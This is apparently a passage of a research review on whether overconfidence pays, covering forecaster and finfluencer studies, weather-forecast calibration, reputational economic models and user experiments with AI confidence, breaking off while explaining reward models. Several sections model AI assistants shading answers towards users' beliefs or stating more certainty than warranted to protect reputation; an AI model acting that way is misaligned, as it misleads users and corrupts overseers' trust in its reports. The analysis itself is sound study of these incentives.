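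Isegoria's blog post *When Confidence Trumps Competence* describes a study that compared confidence with accuracy. Accurate predictions brought forecasters slightly more followers, but confidence had nearly three times the effect. The post is a second-hand account and doesn't explain how the researchers measured confidence or accuracy, so it adds only a little support.

Investors behaved differently on a platform that showed them how influencers had traded. In *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment*, Hull and Qi used a decade of daily trading data from four Nordic countries and found that investors were more likely to subscribe to influencers who had performed well, though they also favoured influencers who traded often, spoke their language or were men. According to NUS IREUS's *The rise of finfluencers and social implications*, the platform kept trading histories visible even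 after users closed their accounts, so nobody could hide a bad record by leaving. StockTwits users, by contrast, could see how often someone posted and how many followers that person had, but not whether the advice made money.

### Rain forecasts

People can check a morning rain forecast by evening. If fast feedback keeps advisers honest, weather forecasters should be well calibrated, and in some respects they are. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) recorded about 169,000 of the American broadcaster's forecasts for 42 places over 14 months. In forecasts up to about a day ahead, when the channel gave a chance of rain between 40% and 90%, it rained about as often as predicted.

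The Weather Channel's lower figures were much less reliable. When it gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. Bickel and Kim suspected the software rather than demand, although people who get soaked probably complain more than people who carried an umbrella for nothing. Forecasters changed a description, such as "partly cloudy", and a program adjusted the percentages to fit. The program counted anything below 30% as dry and seems to have treated all such figures as nearly the same. The resulting error was underconfidence, because the forecaster could have been much surer that the day would stay dry.

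The Weather Channel's forecasts for eight and nine days ahead were overconfident. Almost 40% of them gave either a 0% or a 60% chance of rain. Such differences meant little nine days ahead. It rained between 12% and 32% of the time, depending on the forecast. Human forecasters rarely changed the computer's forecasts for more than six days ahead.

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, then compared The Weather Channel with the National Weather Service, which is a US government agency, and CustomWeather, a company that supplies forecasts to other businesses. They checked almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010 against measurements at 734 weather stations, using a skill score:

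skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier penalty ÷ penalty for always stating the average chance of rain)

A perfect forecaster scores 1. One who does only as well as repeating the long-run average scores 0, and one who does worse scores below 0.

| Days ahead | National Weather Service (cool / warm months) | The Weather Channel (cool / warm months) | CustomWeather (cool / warm months) |
|---|---|---|---|
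| 1 | 0.47 / 0.36 | 0.42 / 0.33 | 0.44 / 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.35 / 0.26 |
| 9 | – | −0.08 / −0.15 | −0.17 / −0.13 |
| 14 | – | – | −0.27 / −0.20 |

The public agency was somewhat more skilful than The Weather Channel. CustomWeather's scores are harder to compare, because its forecasts covered 24 hours instead of 12. The agency wasn't perfectly calibrated either. In warm months, its forecasts three days ahead gave an average 15.8% chance of rain, but it rained 21.9% of the time. Part of that gap may come from the scoring. The agency leaves the chance blank when it is 0% and usually when it is 10%, but the researchers counted every blank as 0%.

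Short-range forecasts may have improved between the two studies. In warm months, The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts averaged 6.4 points too high in the first study and 0.6 points too high in the second. The first study included one summer and far fewer places, so some of the difference could be chance. Both companies' long-range forecasts still had negative skill, meaning the long-run average would have served users better than the specific percentages the companies published.

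Users are unlikely to notice this. By the time the day arrives, they have probably seen several newer forecasts and forgotten the one from nine days before. Even same-day errors are hard to spot without keeping a record. Over 20 days with a "20%" forecast, it should rain about four times if the forecaster is well calibrated, while The Weather Channel's record implies about once. But a well-calibrated forecaster would also see one rainy day or none about 7% of the time if the days were unrelated, so someone who counted for 20 days couldn't be certain that anything was wrong.

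The Weather Channel didn't archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim had to copy them from the website every day. Even a longer record doesn't always show which forecaster to choose. In *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997) compared about a year of Oklahoma City forecasts from the National Weather Service and major local media, and found no clear answer as to who was best.

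### Where AI assistants fit

The table compares these markets with AI assistants on three features that affect whether overconfidence pays.

| Market | When customers can check | What record they can see | How they switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory advice sales | During the game | Past rounds | Choose again each round |
| Political punditry | Up to ten years later | Usually none | Change channel |
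| StockTwits | Days or weeks later | Posts and follower counts, but not returns | Follow someone else |
| Nordic trading platform | Days or weeks later | Full trading history | Subscribe to someone else |
| Rain forecasts | Hours to two weeks later | Usually none, unless someone collects it | Open another forecast |
| AI assistants | Seconds later, or never | Published test scores, but no record for the user's own questions | Open another assistant |

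Users can leave an AI assistant as easily as they can leave most of these advisers. They can check some of its answers faster than a rain forecast, but others are as hard to check as a pundit's ten-year prediction. Users have no running score of its accuracy on either kind, which makes assistants more like StockTwits than the Nordic platform. An AI company can ask its assistant thousands of questions with known answers and measure the calibration that no single user could see.

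In Radzevick and Moore's laboratory market, buyers compared rival advisers before every purchase, whereas chatbot users normally see one answer at a time. Chatbot use is closer to the single-adviser version of the experiment, in which overconfidence still helped sell advice but did not escalate. However, people do compare answers side by side when they rate them to produce preference data, so the pressure that Radzevick and Moore found may be stronger in training than in everyday use.

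## Economic models of an adviser who wants to look reliable

The markets above reward several things at once, including confidence, optimism and a good story. Economists have built simpler models in which an adviser wants only to look well informed and the audience judges the adviser as sensibly as it can. Even then, honesty is often not the adviser's best strategy. In some models the adviser instead leans towards what the audience already believes, and in others the adviser gives bolder answers than the evidence supports.

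### Agreeing with the audience

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, modelled a news outlet whose readers can't directly see how good its information is. Suppose the outlet reports whether a new tax raised or lowered employment, and readers think there is a 70% chance that it lowered employment. They would expect a perfect outlet to report "lowered" 70% of the time. They would expect an outlet that is right 80% of the time to report "lowered" 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), because it would more often mistake a fall for a rise than the reverse.

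As in the Oxford experiments, agreement is therefore weak evidence of quality. If readers first think the outlet is equally likely to be perfect or ordinary, a report of "lowered" raises their estimate of the chance that it is perfect to 53%, and a report of "raised" cuts it to 44%.

An ordinary outlet that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to suppress some unwelcome findings. If readers never learn the truth, it does so until it reports "lowered" as often as a perfect outlet would. Its evidence points to "raised" 38% of the time, eight points more often than a perfect outlet would report it, so it reports "lowered" in about 21% of those cases. Its accuracy falls from 80% to about 78%. In the model, readers want the truth and the outlet wants profits, so neither values agreement for its own sake.

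The argument works only if the outlet's evidence is stronger than the readers' belief. If an outlet is right 60% of the time and contradicts a 70% belief that the answer is "lowered", the belief is still more likely to be right. The outlet's honest best guess would therefore be "lowered" every time, even though its evidence would point that way only 54% of the time. A perfect outlet would say "lowered" less often, so the weaker outlet's reputation would gain from occasional disagreement with readers.

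The bias shrinks as readers become more likely to learn the truth, and disappears once they are likely enough to learn it. Competition can reduce it in the same way, because a rival that covers the same event can expose a false report. Outlets with a common owner have no incentive to expose each other. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that sports editors at the New York Times, whose predictions readers could soon check, did not favour the city's football teams overall. They also found that television news treated the two main candidates in the 2000 US presidential election more evenly where local markets were more competitive.

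Competition looks more helpful in this model than in the laboratory advice market, where it made advisers more overconfident. The model is less reassuring about AI assistants because they answer in private, so a rival can't correct an answer unless the user asks it the same question. Gentzkow and Shapiro also showed that when readers with opposite beliefs choose different outlets, each outlet may slant its reports towards its own readers' beliefs. An assistant could slant its answers differently for every user who reveals an opinion. That would be sycophancy rather than overconfidence, because the reports in this model don't include stated confidence.

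### Forecasts that are too cautious or too bold

A numerical forecast can be too close to what the audience expects or too far from it, while a yes-or-no answer can only agree or disagree with the audience. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, studied an expert who receives private evidence, makes a report and gains or loses reputation when the truth comes out. Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that take no money or effort to send. They showed that the expert almost always has some reason to misreport. The exceptions are special cases, such as when nobody has any prior expectation about the answer.

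How the expert misreports depends on the situation. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and one forecaster has private evidence that points to 6%. If the evidence and the shared expectation are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 4%, halfway between the two. The other two forecasts below come from formulas in a companion paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen's *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006).

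| What the forecaster is trying to do | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Minimise the error | 4.0% |
| Look skilled to an audience that assumes forecasts are honest, without knowing their own skill | 3.0% |
| Win a prize for the closest forecast against very many rivals | 4.5% |

In the second case, an audience that hears 4% infers that the forecaster's evidence pointed to 6%. But the forecaster expects growth of about 4%, so evidence of 6% will probably look inaccurate. A forecast of 3% implies evidence of 4%, which will probably look better. In the third case, most rivals stay fairly close to 2%. A forecaster who correctly predicts something unusual shares the prize with fewer people, and so gains by forecasting a little above the 4% they expect.

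In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen found that forecasters who know how skilled they are have a reason to exaggerate when the audience expects honest forecasts. Skilled forecasters rely more on their own evidence and so depart further from what everyone expects, which makes a bold forecast look like a sign of skill. An AI company that tests its assistant is probably in the same position as these forecasters.

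An audience that understands these incentives isn't systematically fooled, but it still loses information. For example, forecasters who don't know their own skill may convey only whether growth will be above or below 2%, because nobody would believe anything more precise. Honest reporting becomes forecasters' best strategy again if the audience commits in advance to judging them by the size of their errors, much as the Brier score does for probabilities.

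The evidence for these theories is mixed. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which professional forecasts departed too far from expectations, as the contest model predicts. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, tested the reputational model in the laboratory. As the theory predicts, participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reports were truthful, but some results did not fit the standard theory.

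### Competing to come first

The models so far concern what an adviser predicts. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) studied how sure forecasters claim to be. They found that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should usually report a probability closer to 0% or 100% than the one the forecaster believes, even under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

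Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, explain why with an example. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of rain and knows that a rival will say 90%. If the forecaster honestly says 80%, they will beat the rival's score only if it stays dry, which they think has a 20% chance. Saying 95% instead raises their estimated chance of winning to 80%, because they will win whenever it rains, and it increases their expected Brier penalty only from 0.16 to about 0.18. A rival who anticipates this would do best to go above 95%, so the two could escalate much as the competing advice sellers did.

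Forecasters who do this can look overconfident even if their private beliefs are well calibrated. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that someone who knows about the incentive can correct for it, but anyone who takes the forecasts at face value will be too confident.

Real contestants take their rivals into account. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict results in a US college basketball tournament, built one model of the games and another of what his competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues proved that if a contest's result depends only on the forecasts and the outcomes, honesty cannot be strictly the best policy for every forecaster. They propose a lottery in which a better score brings a better chance of winning. With many unrelated events, they would hold one lottery for each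 and give the prize to whoever won the most lotteries, so the best forecaster would almost certainly win.

Evaluating AI assistants with a proper scoring rule might therefore not be enough to keep them honest. If customers noticed only which assistant scored highest, a developer could still gain by making its assistant state more extreme probabilities.

### Choosing between two answers

All of these contests require someone to find out the truth. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who has only a rough idea of the truth, such as a person comparing two chatbots' answers. One system has the correct answer and the other has no information. Each does best when the judge chooses it.

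Competition can support honesty here. In the best outcome for the judge, the informed system tells the truth and the uninformed one guesses with the same distribution as true answers. The judge rejects any answer that contradicts what she knows. If neither does, she tends to choose the one she would have thought less likely in advance, which removes the advantage of giving safe answers. Suppose the correct answer is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the judge's own estimate is off by up to 0.5. She can rule out one answer 58% of the time, and she chooses the informed system 79% of the time overall.

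The result depends on how the rater breaks ties. If she chose at random between plausible answers, the uninformed system would do better by giving middling ones, which are less likely to contradict what she knows. She gains nothing by choosing the less expected answer in a tie, so real raters may not do so. The uninformed system also has to guess, because the model doesn't let it say "I don't know". The model therefore shows how raters could reward truthful answers, but not whether they would reward a system for admitting ignorance.

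### An assistant that falls short of its advertising

In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) applied the reputational approach to AI companies. A company might advertise that its assistant answers 96% of graduate-level mathematics questions correctly, but users can learn little from that about its tax advice. A user with a tax question therefore treats the answer partly as evidence of how reliable the assistant is on tax. The company wants the assistant to look as reliable on tax as it does in the advertisement.

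Suppose a user expects a roof repair to cost £5,000, though such guesses are typically off by about £1,000. The assistant has evidence that points to £7,000. This evidence is advertised as typically off by £500, but on this topic it is typically off by £1,000. The model measures reliability by precision, which is one divided by the square of the typical error. With errors in thousands of pounds, the precision is 1 for the user's expectation, 4 for the evidence as advertised and 1 for the evidence as it actually is.

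The honest answer is an average of the user's expectation and the evidence. The weight on the evidence is:

weight = precision of the evidence ÷ (precision of the evidence + precision of the user's expectation)

The actual evidence gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5, so the honest answer is £6,000, which is £1,000 away from the user's expectation. The advertised evidence would get a weight of 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. A more reliable assistant relies less on what the user already believes, so its honest answers vary more. Over many similar questions, honest answers from an assistant as reliable as advertised would typically be about £890 from the user's expectation, compared with £710 for the actual assistant. If an assistant's answers stay unusually close to what users expect, it probably isn't as good as advertised.

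Before any questions arrive, the company chooses a rule for turning honest answers into reported ones. The user knows the rule but can't tell whether a particular answer came from an assistant as good as advertised or from a weaker one. She may also check the answer, which reveals the true cost. The company wants to leave her as convinced as possible that the assistant is as good as advertised, so it chooses the rule with the smallest loss:

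loss = mismatch + D × (average chance of a check) + average of [chance of a check × (reported answer − honest answer)²] ÷ 2v

- The mismatch is how much the spread of reported answers differs from the spread that the advertised assistant would produce. It matters even if nobody checks.
- The second term is the cost of checks that would arise even if every answer were honest. The weaker assistant's answers tend to be further from the truth, so each check damages its reputation by an average of D, which is 0.292 in this example.
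- The third term is the extra damage when a check exposes an answer that the rule has distorted. Here v measures how far the truth typically falls from the advertised assistant's answers, as a squared distance. It equals 0.2, so an assistant advertised as more precise pays more for any distortion.

Cheng and Reshidi first suppose that users check every answer with the same probability, a. The best rule then multiplies each honest departure from the user's expectation by the same factor, k. With the numbers above, k solves:

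1/k − 0.625k = 2.5a(k − 1)

The left side is how much a little more stretching would reduce the mismatch, and the right side is how much it would add to the penalty for distortion. If nobody checks, the right side is zero, so k is the square root of 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.26, and the assistant reports about £6,265. If users check everything, k falls to about 1.09 and the assistant reports about £6,093.

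The next table shows the company's loss under three rules when users check every answer. The first column gives the report for the roof under each rule.

| Reported cost | Mismatch | Checks on honest answers | Distortion | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £6,000 (honest) | 0.0475 | 0.2919 | 0 | 0.3394 |
| £6,093 | 0.0194 | 0.2919 | 0.0108 | 0.3221 |
| £6,265 | 0 | 0.2919 | 0.0877 | 0.3796 |

Checking doesn't restore honesty, because the penalty for a small distortion is very small. Stretching every departure by 1% reduces the mismatch by about 0.0037 and adds only about 0.0001 to the penalty. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, enough checking does make the outlet honest, because the outlet can only report "raised" or "lowered" and so can't exaggerate slightly.

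"Exaggeration" in this model means giving a bolder answer, not stating a higher probability. The assistant reports £6,265 without saying how sure it is. For a user convinced that a diet works very well, an exaggerated answer would be too sceptical, and it could still contain many hedges. The model therefore doesn't directly show that companies gain from overconfidence.

### Checking only the surprises

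People may be more likely to check answers that surprise them than answers that confirm what they thought, which can reverse the result. A weaker assistant loses reputation on average when someone checks its answer, even if the answer was honest. The company can't avoid this loss by changing the assistant's answers if users check every answer equally often. But if users mostly check surprising answers, the company can avoid some checks by moving answers closer to what users expect. Cheng and Reshidi call such answers sycophantic.

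In the roof example, the best rule makes some answers sycophantic if users check fewer than about 19% of the least surprising answers and the checking rate rises steeply to nearly 100% for surprising ones. When the gap between the advertised and actual assistants is larger, much less checking is enough to produce sycophancy. In one of Cheng and Reshidi's examples, the weight on the evidence is 0.97 for the advertised assistant and 0.3 for the actual one. If users check a quarter of all answers at random, the best rule exaggerates every departure from the user's belief by about 19%. If they instead check no fully expected answers, and the rate rises to a quarter for surprising ones, the best rule moves about 85% of answers towards the user's belief and exaggerates the rest.

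Gentzkow and Shapiro's outlet also shifts its reports towards what its audience believes, but it does so to look reliable. This works on yes-or-no questions because a better source agrees with a well-founded belief more often. When the answer is an amount, agreement makes a source look worse, because a better source departs further from the belief. Cheng and Reshidi's company accepts looking worse in order to avoid checks.

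Cheng and Reshidi's model predicts that sycophancy will fade on topics where the assistant is almost as reliable as advertised, and also on topics where it knows almost nothing. When it knows almost nothing, honest answers would nearly repeat the user's belief and reveal how little the assistant knows, so the company has to spread the answers out. Cheng and Reshidi cite a 2026 study in which models adopted a wrong answer from a self-proclaimed expert more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. That result fits their model, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as models knowing elementary mathematics better.

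### How realistic the assumptions are

Cheng and Reshidi treat users' checking habits as fixed, but they also find that checking surprising answers more often is only sometimes rational. If assistants were honest, a surprising answer would be more likely than an unsurprising one to come from a reliable assistant, so a user who wanted only an accurate estimate would have less reason to check it. Checking surprising answers more often makes sense if mistakes in them do enough extra harm, as when an answer persuades someone to abandon a plan. But this analysis assumes honest answers. Users who knew that a company was shading its unsurprising answers would have a reason to check those more, and the model doesn't cover what would happen after that.

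Another assumption is that the company commits publicly to its rule. The commitment is fairly realistic, because a company shapes an assistant's behaviour mostly in training and can't weigh each question as it arrives. It is much less realistic to assume that users know the rule, or how widely a better assistant's answers would vary. Exaggeration may not depend on users knowing these things, since in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, forecasters who know their own skill are tempted to exaggerate to an audience that assumes they are honest. However, ordinary users may not see a bold answer as a sign of quality, and then the company would gain little from exaggerating.

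The model also gives the company no direct reward for agreeing with users. If users like agreement for its own sake, as some studies of AI assistants suggest, this preference would pull answers back towards their beliefs and could outweigh the incentive to exaggerate. Cheng and Reshidi argue that removing rewards for agreement from training would not necessarily end sycophancy, because companies could still gain by avoiding checks.

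The assistant in Cheng and Reshidi's model never says how sure it is, which is the model's most important omission for the question of honest uncertainty. An honest assistant would say that its £6,000 estimate was typically off by about £710, while the assistant that the company advertises would typically be off by about £450. Stating £710 would reveal the weakness that the company wants to hide, so the company would presumably prefer the assistant to claim £450, which would be overconfident. A single check would rarely expose the claim, because the true cost would often fall within £450 of the estimate. Stated confidence might also prevent the check, since participants in the weight-guessing experiments bought less feedback when their adviser sounded sure. The model includes neither effect, so it may understate how much a company could gain from an assistant that sounds too certain.

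## How people respond to confidence in AI answers

Most of the evidence so far concerns human advisers, and users may respond differently to an AI's confidence. Experiments with AI advice can show how, but they measure several things: trust (how likely the user thinks the AI is to be right), reliance (whether the user follows its advice), accuracy (whether the user's final decision is correct), and demand (whether the user wants to use the same assistant again).

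One of these outcomes can occur without the others, and only a user's return would be direct evidence of demand. For example, a user might trust an answer less because it contains a hedge, follow it anyway for lack of a better idea, turn out to be wrong, and still come back the next day because the assistant was candid.

### How sure an AI seems

People tend to see AI as more confident than a person who behaves the same way. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) had participants watch an agent make choices, such as which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rate how confident it seemed from 0 to 100. The researchers sometimes described the agent as a person and sometimes as a robot, but generated its choices and response times the same way in both cases. In the first experiment, 113 participants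 gave the robot an average rating of 54 and the person an average of 46. Participants also considered the robot more trustworthy.

The difference appeared again when the agents chose which of two countries had the larger population, a task closer to what people ask chatbots. It was not significant when the agents judged the emotion on a face. In a further experiment, participants were more willing to change their own choice on an algorithm's advice than on another person's.

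Beliefs about accuracy explain at least part of this. In the last experiment, participants first watched one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. The researchers then made the two equally accurate, but participants still thought the formerly better one seemed more confident. Participants also thought agents were more confident when the agents responded faster. A reputable chatbot that replies within seconds may therefore seem confident whatever words it uses. But the agents in these experiments only made choices, so the results don't show that a written answer sounds more confident when people believe a chatbot wrote it.

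In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read a model's answers to questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to each answer in its internal calculations, which users don't normally see. UC Irvine (2025) noted when announcing the results that chatbots did not automatically include wording that indicated their level of confidence.

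The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring between 0.75 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the two models used for this part, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, got only about half of them right. Participants would probably have overestimated the models less on easier questions. All the models in the study are several generations old, although the experiment tested readers as much as models.

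Length was one thing that misled readers. In a second experiment, each participant saw answers whose length varied from question to question. Some had full explanations, with a median length of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Others had explanations of about 24 to 34 words, or were bare statements of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Participants were more confident in longer answers but no better at telling which ones were right, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. A long explanation can thus make an answer more convincing without claiming any more certainty, and might partly cancel out a hedge at the start.

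### When hedging helps

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the opening of each explanation, so that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer. Participants' estimates rose at each step, for all three models and both kinds of question. People evidently understand verbal hedges and adjust their trust accordingly.

To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers reanalyzed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In those cases, participants' estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This analysis only simulated honest wording, because no participant used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its chances of being right.

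Better-placed trust did not lead to better decisions. When participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell more easily which answers were doubtful, but they didn't know enough about the subjects to pick better ones. A hedge is more useful to people who have some expertise or can look the answer up.

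It also matters whether a hedge is in the first person. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a 2024 finding by Kim and colleagues that people relied less on an AI's wrong answer if it began "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", was less effective. In Gaertig and Simmons's sports experiments, participants rated human advisers lower for saying "I am not sure". If AI users react the same way, they could like the first-person hedge less even though it protects them better, but an effect on reliance doesn't by itself show what people like.

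### Confidence labels on good and bad advice

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI's confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI labelled highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the suggestions so that 10 were right and 10 wrong. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved only about 26% of the puzzles, so the AI was right more often than they were.

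On eight puzzles, the AI labelled right suggestions as high confidence and wrong ones as low confidence. It did the reverse on seven and was moderately confident on the remaining five. Its advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted the suggestion, but by only 2 when the label was misleading.

Misleading labels caused two kinds of mistake. Participants could give up a right answer because of wrong advice, or keep a wrong answer despite right advice. The next table gives the odds of each mistake. Odds above 1 mean that participants made the mistake more often than they avoided it.

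| AI's stated confidence | Giving up a right answer for wrong advice | Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

High confidence made wrong advice more damaging, but low confidence led participants to reject most of the correct advice they needed. An assistant that hedged everything would therefore also serve its users badly. The puzzles themselves could explain some of the differences, because every participant saw them in the same order, with the same advice and confidence label on each.

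The labels were also nearly useless as a guide, since they were accurate eight times and misleading seven times. Participants still followed them. They may have had little chance to learn that the labels were unreliable, because the procedure did not include telling them the solutions.

Other evidence suggests that people seldom notice when an AI is overconfident or underconfident. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants with an overconfident AI noticed the problem, as did only 29% of those with an underconfident AI. People with the overconfident AI followed its wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for people whose AI was well calibrated, yet the two groups' trust in the AI did not differ significantly. This weakens the idea that users will stop using an AI because it is overconfident.

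### Showing which parts are uncertain

A chatbot's answer often mixes well-established facts with guesses, and readers can't tell from a single hedge which parts are guesses. Villavicencio and colleagues tested more specific warnings on 192 people in the United States, none of whom worked in medicine. Each participant answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

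One group saw no sign of uncertainty. A second saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that broke the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. The last group saw the answer with the less certain words shaded in red.

| Where uncertainty appeared | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI (1–5) | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct answers |
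|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67.4% | 3.58 | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 3.50 | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 3.44 | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 73.0% | 3.62 | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Shading individual words made participants significantly more likely to agree with the AI. A warning should do the opposite if half the answers are wrong. This may be because red words make the unmarked ones look safe. The bar and the diagram left agreement about the same but made participants less confident in their own final answers. None of the formats significantly changed confidence in the AI, the share of correct answers, or participants' trust in the system at the end.

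The diagram also discouraged checking. Participants who saw it opened a link for an estimated 32% of the questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty. In the weight-guessing experiments described earlier, people bought less feedback when their adviser sounded sure. A detailed display of doubt had a similar effect here, perhaps because it made participants feel that the AI had already done the checking.

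Skipping a search would save effort if the scores were dependable, but participants who did so were relying on the model's own estimates of its uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select these estimates for quality because they wanted to reflect current practice, in which models are often overconfident when they are wrong. Besides its scores, the diagram differed from the other formats by laying out arguments on both sides, and those arguments may have been what reassured people.

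### When an AI answers and nobody knows

Marcoccia and colleagues, whose experiments on saying "I don't know" came up earlier, studied what happens when people would do better with no answer at all, not even a hedged one. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives or the colour of a cartoon turtle. Such details rarely appear in online text, and the AI model in the study almost always got them wrong.

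In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In another, participants rated their confidence in each answer, averaging 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

Financial incentives helped only a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the first of these, participants with access to AI got 17% of the questions right and declined 2%. That implies an average loss of about 38 cents over six questions, whereas declining all six would have lost them nothing. Participants without AI got 33% right and declined 21%, which implies a loss of about 8 cents.

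The advice affected people even when they had not asked for it. When the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, as AI answers often do above search results, and no money was at stake, participants declined 1% of the time instead of 35%.

Marcoccia and colleagues did not vary how sure the AI sounded, so these experiments show the effect of making an answer available, not of wording it confidently. A hedged answer might have left more people willing to decline to answer. The advice was also unusually bad by design. People using an AI that is usually right would have good reason to say "I don't know" less often, but the researchers point out that nobody has tested whether the drop would be as large.

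The result matters for the commercial hypothesis because it suggests that users might not appreciate the benefit of abstention. An assistant that declined to answer the film questions would have spared people many mistakes. But the participants who received wrong answers felt much more confident afterward, and that confidence would give them no reason to prefer an assistant that declined.

### Do users prefer the confident assistant?

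A usefulness rating is the closest these experiments come to measuring demand. After each puzzle, Fregosi and colleagues asked participants to rate the usefulness of the AI's support on a four-point scale from "not at all useful" to "extremely useful". Ratings averaged 2.48 for advice with high stated confidence, 2.24 for medium and 1.87 for low. Participants also gave higher ratings to advice whose confidence label was accurate (2.21) than to advice whose label was misleading (2.09).

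People therefore valued both confidence and calibration, but the gap between high and low confidence was about five times the gap between fitting and misleading labels. The smaller gap is harder to interpret, because it could mean that participants sometimes recognised a right answer once the AI had suggested it, or it could reflect differences between the puzzles with fitting labels and those with misleading ones.

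If an assistant attached high confidence to everything and its ratings stayed at 2.48, it would beat the 2.21 for well-labelled advice by about a quarter of a point. This rough estimate probably overstates what a company would gain by exaggerating, because a label that never changed would soon mean little, and participants had no chance to see the consequences of the AI's confident mistakes. But smaller exaggerations would also help, since changing some "low" labels to "medium" would raise the assistant's ratings too.

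A low rating for doubtful advice may also be fair, because doubtful advice is less helpful than solid advice, even when it is honestly labeled. Participants rated each piece of advice separately, so they might still have preferred an AI that warned them about doubtful advice over one that didn't.

The comments that Villavicencio and colleagues collected give some support to that possibility. Participants largely liked the bar for the whole answer and the diagram of reasoning steps, but were divided over the shaded words, which some found helpful for deciding what to check. So at least some users welcome visible uncertainty, though commenting on an interface in a paid study is different from choosing an assistant to use at home.

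In most of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, participants could choose whether to consult the AI. In one experiment, participants with no money at stake asked for advice on an average of 5.3 of the six questions. When wrong answers cost them money, they asked on 4.5. People who bear the consequences of errors may want fewer ready answers, but a drop of 0.8 questions is small given that the AI was nearly always wrong. Participants also had only one AI to consult, so their choices don't show whether they would have preferred a more cautious one.

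A direct test would give people two equally accurate assistants, one well calibrated and the other overconfident, to use for several weeks on their own questions. Researchers would record which one people returned to or paid for, including after it had been wrong about something important. Fregosi, Steyvers, Villavicencio and their colleagues instead gave each participant a single source of advice for one session, with no option to switch to a more or less confident one.

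These experiments only partly support the first link of the hypothesis. People rate confident AI advice as more useful when they see it, but the experiments don't show that they would abandon an honest assistant for an overconfident one. With longer use, the preference could strengthen if people grew tired of hedges, or reverse if they remembered the confident mistakes. Companies may respond to the immediate preference in either case, because the people who compare answers for preference data also judge them one at a time, usually before anything has gone wrong.

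## How ratings and test scores train models to sound sure

When someone compares two AI answers for a developer, their choice can affect how a later model replies to millions of other people. Even a slight preference for confident wording could therefore have a large effect. Developers also train and select models by their test scores, which can encourage unwarranted certainty even if nobody prefers confident wording.

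### From a rater's choice to a trained model

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes three stages of preference training. Developers first train the assistant on examples of good answers. They then use preference data to train a reward model. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to make the assistant produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose a user asks when a treaty was signed and the model produces two answers: "It was signed in 1848" and "I think it was signed in 1848, but I'm not certain". A rater picks one. After many such choices, the reward model learns scores that reproduce how often raters pick each kind of answer:

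chance that raters choose A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

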